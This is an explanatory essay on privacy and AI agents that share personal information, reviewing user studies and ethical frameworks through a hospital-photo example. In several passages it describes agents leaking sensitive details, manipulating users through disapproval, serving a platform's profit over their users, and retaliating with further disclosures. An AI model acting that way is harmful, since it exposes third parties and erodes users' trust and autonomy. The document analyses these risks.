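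Guo and colleagues also measured how much participants in the same condition agreed about a scenario. On their scale, 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

| Participant's role | Person shares | AI agent shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Recipient | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Person the information concerns | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Agreement among people was modest in all cases and lower when an AI agent was involved. The drop was significant for senders and recipients but not for the people the information was about. General norms and predictions from similar users may therefore be even weaker guides to what an agent should share than to what its user should share. People may agree more as they get used to such agents, so this result could soon be out of date.

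### Whether users notice what they approve

Many designs rely on the user to approve a message before the agent sends it. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, 2024), 64% of the 300 participants said they would rather review an agent's message than have it sent automatically. The study also tested whether participants noticed unwanted disclosures when they reviewed a message.

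Each participant first wrote a message for one of six scenarios, such as telling their mother about work or posting about an upcoming trip. They then read an agent's version, which always contained sensitive details, and said whether they preferred their own, preferred the agent's or thought both were good. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had chosen. Participants then saw a list of the sensitive details, with the recipient and the people affected, and rated how harmful disclosing each one would be. The researchers could therefore judge each choice by that participant's own standard.

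People's own drafts disclosed 15.7% of the details they later rated as harmful. With the agent, the rate would rise to 38.4% if only those who preferred its message sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both messages also sent the agent's. 48% of people preferred or accepted the agent's version.

Only 28% of participants chose their own draft and gave privacy as a reason. Another 20% kept their own draft mostly for other reasons, such as wanting it to sound like them. Zhang and colleagues point out that this second group's protection is accidental and could disappear as agents get better at imitating their users. A further 21% wrote fairly careful drafts, accepted the agent's version anyway, and later recognised the harm. They often liked the extra detail that caused it.

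The researchers picked messages that leaked, so the results don't show how often agents leak. The messages also came from models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But better models may not make reviewers more alert, since people who rarely find a mistake tend to check less carefully. Participants had also just written their own version, which most real users won't do, so they had something to compare with the agent's. On the other hand, seeing a list of possible harms may have led some participants to rate details as harmful that they would not otherwise have minded.

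A user's approval protects other people even less reliably than it protects the user. Participants who played a therapist posting about a patient's progress, or an editor with inside information about a book, rated the disclosures as less harmful on average than participants who risked revealing their own finances or travel plans did. If a therapist's agent asks only the therapist, it may get permission without anyone having considered the patient.

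These results also affect the rule for when to ask, which assumed that the user would answer correctly. In the example of the street photo, if a user who would object fails to notice the street half the time, asking has an expected loss of 1 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 6. Withholding the photo has an expected loss of only 3.96, so the agent should not rely on a question such as "Post this photo?" If it asks "This photo shows your street. Post it publicly?" and such a user then misses the problem only one time in ten, the expected loss of asking falls to 2, which makes it the best option again.

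The study gives some evidence that more specific questions help. The share of participants who raised privacy concerns about the agent rose from 15% to 37% after they read its message and saw the list of sensitive details. OpenAI (2026) published, but did not endorse, a similar idea from participants in its privacy hackathon. Their tool, Ghost, would highlight risky parts of a post just before the user publishes it, explain what others could infer, and offer to post, edit or cancel. It would also adjust how often it warned each user. The report contains no test of whether people would notice more risks.

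### Correcting what is already shared

The agent and the user will both miss some disclosures, and people also change their minds about old ones. In *From Fragmentation to Integration*, Xu and Li (2026) interviewed 12 people who were worried about their data across several apps. One had joined social media at 13 and later hid some of their posts from the public. Others deleted their histories by hand or had given up trying. Xu and Li used these problems to develop nine ideas for AI agents, which they presented as short picture stories to 116 people, who each ranked three.

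The three most popular ideas all dealt with information the user had already shared:

- an agent that shows what is publicly visible about the user's accounts and suggests how to make them harder to link
- an agent that regularly asks about the user's preferences and adjusts old posts to match
- an agent that deletes the user's history at set intervals.

The first would need the user's approval for important steps, while the other two would work without supervision. This may be compatible with the general distrust of assistants that decide for the user in Marky and colleagues' study, because the number of decisions differs. A user with thousands of old posts faces far more decisions than one with five requests a day, and people in that study wanted the assistant to have more autonomy as the number of decisions grew.

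The least popular idea was an agent that would learn other people's privacy preferences to protect them. The reason is unclear because the nine ideas differed in many ways besides timing and autonomy. The picture stories also showed each agent working as intended, but some participants still worried that an agent would misread important details, serve a company's interests or expose everything at once if someone hacked it.

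Cleaning up afterwards is a useful addition to asking the user first but a poor replacement for it. An agent can delete a post, but not the copies that other people have saved. It can also mistakenly delete something the user cannot recover, such as the only copy of a family photo. Hiding old posts for a while before deleting them would give the user time to object.

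## When an agent should follow its user's values

An agent could predict its user's choices perfectly, have the user's approval for everything it did, and still do something wrong. De Font-Reaulx treats values as psychological facts, and a model that describes those facts does not establish whether it is right to act on them. Murukannaiah and colleagues point out that an agent may fail to follow a good instruction, but may also "correctly follow an unethical directive". Tests of predictive accuracy cannot detect the second problem, because an agent can score perfectly while carrying out a harmful wish.

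Suppose Rosa visits her friend Leah in hospital and takes a photo of her in bed. Rosa tells her agent to share the photo with all 400 of her followers, including some of Leah's colleagues. Leah has not said whether she minds. The agent has learned that Rosa ranks getting her own way above every other value. Researchers have proposed at least four standards for what the agent should do.

### The agent as its user's moral proxy

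In healthcare, a moral proxy makes decisions for a patient who is unable to make them. In *Technology as Moral Proxy*, Millar (2015) argues that devices can play the same role. His main example is an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart when it detects a dangerous rhythm. Whether the device is switched on or off settles the moral question of whether to attempt resuscitation, so the setting should match the patient's wishes. In this account, an ideal proxy makes no decisions of its own and only conveys what the patient wants.

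Millar applies the same reasoning to a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has fallen in the road or swerve into a wall and kill its passenger, Steve. If the manufacturer has programmed the car to protect Steve, the car is the manufacturer's proxy, although Steve might feel obliged to risk his life for a child. Millar considers this paternalistic even if the manufacturer makes the choice Steve would have made. He wants designers to leave such choices to users and explain what the choices involve. The best argument for this position is that an agent will always act on somebody's values. If they aren't Rosa's, they will probably be those of the software company that provides her agent, which has no obvious authority over her friendships.

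As Rosa's proxy, the agent would post the photo. But Millar gives Steve the decision because Steve's life is at risk and the manufacturer's is not. That is a reason to favor Steve over the manufacturer, but not over the child, whose life is also at risk. Most of the risk from posting the hospital photo falls on Leah, so by the same reasoning the decision should be hers. A medical proxy decides about the patient's care, and nobody would let Rosa's proxy refuse an operation for Leah. The proxy view is much more convincing when the user bears the consequences, as when a restaurant asks for Rosa's phone number.

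Even human proxies have limited authority. Millar's dissertation, *Technological Moral Proxies and the Ethical Limits of Automating Decision-Making*, cites a Canadian case in which parents refused routine surgery for their severely disabled seven-year-old son because they believed it would only prolong his suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that the refusal was not in his best interests. Millar proposes using established norms for medical proxies to guide the design and governance of machines that make ethical decisions for their users.

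One of those norms, informed consent, is hard to meet for an agent that learns values from behaviour. In Millar's view, someone who relies on a default setting without understanding it may not have given informed consent, so users should have to switch on morally important settings themselves. By that standard, Rosa's agent should show her the value ordering it has inferred and ask whether to act on it, since she may not expect "getting my own way" to be at the top.

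### The user's values within limits set by justice

Rosa can let an agent make her own decisions for her, but she cannot give it authority over Leah that she does not have herself. This is the main reason to limit how far an agent follows its user. Murukannaiah and colleagues express such limits through "ethical postures". An individual posture determines how an agent responds to the values of other people its actions affect. A system of users and agents also has a posture, which might be utilitarian, maximising total welfare, or egalitarian, minimising differences in how well people's preferences are satisfied. Murukannaiah and colleagues want an agent's actions to reflect the postures of its user, the other people concerned and the system. Elessar, which draws on Rawls's maximin principle, is one attempt to build such an agent.

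The choice of posture can determine whether the photo gets posted. Suppose each of Rosa's 400 followers would gain 0.1 from seeing it and Leah would lose 30. A utilitarian system would favour posting because the total gain of 40 exceeds Leah's loss, but an egalitarian system would not, because Leah would end up far worse off than everyone else. "Justice to others" can therefore set different limits, and somebody has to choose between them.

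Leah's consent would make the choice easier. Consent can make an action legitimate when it would otherwise infringe on someone's autonomy or authority, but legal scholars disagree about what it is. If it is a choice in Leah's mind, an agent could try to infer it from the pictures she posts of herself, but if it is an act of communication, she has to say yes. For a hospital photo, the agent should surely wait for her to say yes, since asking takes one message and a wrong guess is hard to undo. Murukannaiah and colleagues note that most writing on consent is about judging apparent violations after the fact, as a court does, whereas an agent has to decide whether there is consent before it acts.

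A user may hold harmful values, but a designer does not always have to judge them. Rosa's wish to get her own way is common, and it is harmless when she is choosing a film. The agent only has to judge whether posting this photo wrongs Leah. Refusing is also only a small inconvenience to Rosa, because she can post the photo by hand. The refusal is meant to protect Leah rather than to protect Rosa from herself, so it is not paternalism in the usual sense.

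This defence becomes weaker as people rely more on agents. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect agents eventually to perform most of the tasks for which people now use the internet. Companies could then use limits built into the agents to enforce their own rules, legitimate or not. If Rosa could post only through her agent, its refusal would amount to a ban. That is a reason to keep the limits few and public, and to give users a way to challenge them.

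### Agreement among everyone with a stake

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, propose that no stakeholder should set an agent's limits alone. In their design, each stakeholder has a set of norms, from which a program builds arguments for and against an action. They aim to reach an agreement without taking a majority vote or always favouring the law, the manufacturer or the user.

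In one example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana in a place where it is illegal. The home has three options: take no action, tell the parents, or tell both the parents and the police.

| Argument | Source | Claim | Values served |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | parents | tell the parents, not the police | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B | law | alert the police | health, legality |
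| C | manufacturer | do not alert the police | good to consumers, privacy |
| D | teenager | medical use would not count as illegal | none |
| E | sensors and background knowledge | the use is recreational | none |

The program looks for groups of arguments that do not conflict with each other and that counter every attack from outside the group. E defeats D, and B conflicts with both A and C, so the largest such groups are {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The program chooses between them using a ranking of values, which in the example is legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers and health.

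Under a rule that Liao and colleagues call democratic, one group is at least as good as another if, for every value the other serves, it serves one that is at least as important. B serves legality, the top value, so the house alerts the police. When the values have a single ranking, this rule depends only on each group's most important value, so the parents and the manufacturer could add any number of lesser values without changing the result. An alternative "elitist" rule in effect compares the groups' least important values, which produces a tie here because health is the lowest value in both.

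The later design in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) relies less on a ranking. It first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the matter. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, and it uses rules about whose view takes priority in the context only if that fails. According to *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), keeping the stakeholders separate makes the norms more flexible, and the arguments may make decisions easier to explain.

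Combining norms could settle Rosa's case. Suppose the hospital has a norm that a picture of a patient on a ward counts as health information, and Leah has one that nobody may share her health information without asking her. Neither norm alone rules out the post, but together they do. The agent could also give Rosa that explanation.

This works only if Leah is one of the stakeholders. Stakeholders can't be available for every decision, so each has to supply norms in advance. In the smart home, the stakeholders are the family, the manufacturer and the legal system, but not a visiting friend. A sharing agent would need a standing representative for anyone who might appear in a photo, and the agent's designer would have to guess that person's norms.

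Liao and colleagues also leave open who should rank the values. They expect certification authorities to provide priorities for systems like theirs, but suggest that users could set the order when a system is not critical. If Rosa set it, she would put getting her own way first. Her argument would then beat Leah's appeal to privacy under either rule, and the agent would again be little more than her proxy. People who join later may also have an unfair advantage, because they can write their norms after seeing everyone else's. Rosa could add a norm that photos from her visits count as her own memories, not as anyone's health information.

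### What the user would want on reflection

Rosa's habits may not match what she would want if she thought about it. In *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) distinguish revealed preferences from considered ones. Revealed preferences are what people pick from the options they know about. Considered preferences are what they would pick if they were well informed, had more options and could resist their impulses. For example, many people dislike the outrage on social media but still engage with it. The paper concerns systems that choose what people see online, but the distinction also applies to what people share.

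Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise a common way of inferring preferences from choices:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × expected utility of that choice),

where β measures how reliably a person picks the better option. Suppose Rosa has posted nine of her last ten photos of friends. With β at 1, the best estimate is that posting is worth about 2.2 more to her than holding back, because exp(2.2) is about 9. The model treats any mistakes as random noise. If Rosa usually posts on impulse and regrets it later, the agent will mistake a consistent weakness for a strong preference.

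Tan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that some values may have no common measure. Rosa may have no settled view of how to weigh her own wishes against Leah's privacy until a case makes her think about it. In that case, an agent that reports a precise trade-off would be describing something that does not exist.

To help Rosa reflect, the agent could tell her that Leah's manager is among her followers, offer to send the photo to three close friends and suggest waiting an hour. She might well change her mind. De Font-Reaulx leaves open a harder case, in which someone wants to smoke only because they wrongly believe that it hardly affects their health. An AI must decide whether to serve their actual wish or the one they would have if they knew the facts. With the photo, the agent can often avoid this choice by giving Rosa the facts and letting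 her decide again.

But if Rosa is calm and fully informed and still wants to post, her considered preferences give the agent no reason to stop. Reflection can correct her mistakes about what she wants without making her more considerate. Tan and colleagues therefore think an assistant should follow the standards of its role, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those standards. A good human assistant would probably ask whether Leah had agreed to the photo. This is close to the Jiminy approach, but the stakeholders agree on standards for the role instead of arguing over each case.

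Nobody can observe a considered preference directly, so a provider could claim that its customers would, on reflection, want almost anything. Lazar and colleagues suggest recording a user's preferences in plain language so that the user can read and correct them. They admit that this takes effort many users would rather avoid, and that there is no easy solution.

### Considerate agents and inconsiderate ones

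An agent that takes other people's interests into account may do badly against one that doesn't. Suppose Rosa and Leah each have an embarrassing photo of the other. Whoever posts a photo gains 3, and the person in it loses 5.

| | Leah's agent holds back | Leah's agent posts |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa's agent holds back** | Rosa 0, Leah 0 | Rosa −5, Leah 3 |
| **Rosa's agent posts** | Rosa 3, Leah −5 | Rosa −2, Leah −2 |

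If Leah's agent is considerate and Rosa's is not, Rosa gains 3 and Leah loses 5. Whatever Leah's agent does, Rosa is better off if hers posts, and the same is true for Leah. People who notice this may switch to less considerate agents until everyone loses 2, even though everyone would be better off if all the agents held back.

Murukannaiah and colleagues discuss two things that could discourage this, sanctions from other people or their agents and a form of guilt. Norms cannot physically prevent Rosa's agent from posting, but they provide a basis for holding someone to account. In the example, a penalty above 3 would outweigh the gain from posting. If Leah notices only half of such posts, the penalty would have to be above 6. An agent builds up guilt on its user's behalf when it acts against someone else's values, and this discourages it from doing so again. However, guilt restrains only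 agents whose designers included it, so it does not protect Leah from agents built without it.

Leah's agent could also retaliate by posting its photo of Rosa. This would limit Leah's loss to 2 in the table and might deter Rosa next time, but it would punish one privacy violation with another, and the photo may also show someone who did nothing wrong. Refusing Rosa's agent a favour, such as automatic access to Leah's calendar, seems a better response.

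Fixed limits are harder to exploit than case-by-case weighing of interests, which rewards people for exaggerating. If an agent never posts a photo of a patient without consent, nobody can get a better outcome by claiming to feel strongly. But fixed limits are less flexible, which matters when, for instance, a patient cannot answer and the family urgently needs to find them.

### Steering the user and replacing deliberation

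When Rosa's agent suggests asking Leah first, it also influences Rosa. Lazar and colleagues welcome "value-aligned nudging", in which an agent encourages choices that fit the user's values. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that agents could manipulate people by expressing approval or disapproval of their tastes and decisions. In *Promises and Perils in Moralizing Technologies*, Schiaffonati identifies threats to human autonomy and opaque design choices as challenges for technologies built to shape moral decisions. ELVIRA may have influenced people in this way, since those who saw its recommendations wrote more about fairness than those who saw other methods' recommendations.

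One reply is that no design is neutral, since a large "Post" button also steers Rosa, in the other direction. A more important test is whether the influence gives her a reason she can assess and reject. The message "Leah's manager follows you" gives her one. A disappointed tone, or an extra screen that appears only when she makes the inconsiderate choice, influences her even if she doesn't know why it is there. The agent should also be honest about whose interests it is considering. If it suggests a smaller audience for Leah's sake, it should not tell Rosa that this is what she really wants.

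Users may also stop thinking about such decisions. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* compares automated decisions to an aircraft's autopilot. Pilots now supervise corrections they used to make themselves, but they still know how to fly. Similarly, people could exercise their autonomy by setting rules and reviewing unusual cases, though the essay raises the question of whether this is enough.

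Users of sharing agents probably fare worse than pilots, who have to train and pass tests, whereas Rosa could go years without considering what a friend would want her to share. In the study by Zhang, Guo and Li, many people accepted an agent's message that disclosed details they later judged harmful, so supervising an agent cannot simply replace deliberation. If people form their preferences by thinking about reasons, a user who only approves suggestions also gives the agent little new evidence about her values, and much of what it learns will reflect its own earlier advice. A designer could reduce the problem by automating routine choices that affect only the user and asking her to decide for herself when someone else has more to lose.

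### Conflicts between the user and the provider

All four positions assume that the agent is trying to meet the chosen standard, but the company that runs it may have other aims. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, such as matchmakers, who deal with both. They describe today's large platforms as self-interested go-betweens that also shape what each side can do. They expect successful agents to work the same way by default, because the platforms already have the users and the data and need a return on their investment in AI. Such a "platform agent" could hold as much information about its user as a close friend does and use it for the company's benefit. That information would also make it hard for the user to switch to a competitor, whose agent would start without it.

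Suppose Rosa's provider also owns the social network. It earns more when people post and react to posts, and it learns from the photo that Leah is ill. An agent that follows Rosa's values here would look loyal while doing what suits the company. The company could influence any of the four approaches by choosing a proxy's default settings, giving bystanders a low weight, presenting its commercial interests as the manufacturer's norms, or defining what users would want on reflection.

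*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) argues that a model cannot be both a trusted agent for its user and a system optimised for a platform's profit. Improving a model optimised for profit would only make it better at holding users' attention and making money from it. The paper proposes that users own agents that act as their fiduciaries, putting their users' interests first. "Cannot" may be too strong, since lawyers also profit from the people they represent. But lawyers have professional duties and can lose the right to practise, and agent providers would need a comparable constraint.

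Kapoor and colleagues propose "agent advocates", which would serve only their users and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. They call for three measures to support them:

- broad public access to computing power and to capable models that platforms do not own
- open standards for safety and for agents to work with different services
- market regulation that stops platforms from shutting out competitors.

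Running an agent locally would help keep Rosa's data away from the company, but it would not remove a bias the model's maker had trained into it. Access to independent models is therefore as important as where the agent runs.

An advocate that acts only for Rosa would still post the photo of Leah. Loyalty protects users from their providers but doesn't protect other people, so it needs limits like those Murukannaiah and colleagues propose. Kapoor and colleagues imagine each side of a transaction having its own representative. That would help if Leah had an agent and Rosa's agent had to consult it, but many people in photos will have neither protection.

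Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy and security?* examines the launch of OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and connect to a user's email and calendar. The organisation wants companies to build in privacy from the start, treat security as a core design principle and give users adequate controls. It also objects that OpenAI trained on most individual customers' data unless they opted out, while excluding business and student accounts by default. It thinks training should be opt-in for everyone.

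At the launch, OpenAI answered that "you're always in control". Privacy International reports that the agent asked for confirmation before consequential actions, and that users could delete browsing data and individual memories or log out of websites. OpenAI also said that it had taken steps against manipulation by malicious web content and that the agent's browser did not store data users entered, but it acknowledged that giving an agent direct access to personal data created new risks. Privacy International thought this left users to make the trade-offs when they decided what to share with the agent. The details may have changed since the launch, but OpenAI's replies mostly concern the user's control over her own account. If Rosa's agent reads her messages about Leah's illness, Leah cannot delete the agent's memory of them, opt out of training or ask what the agent remembers about her.
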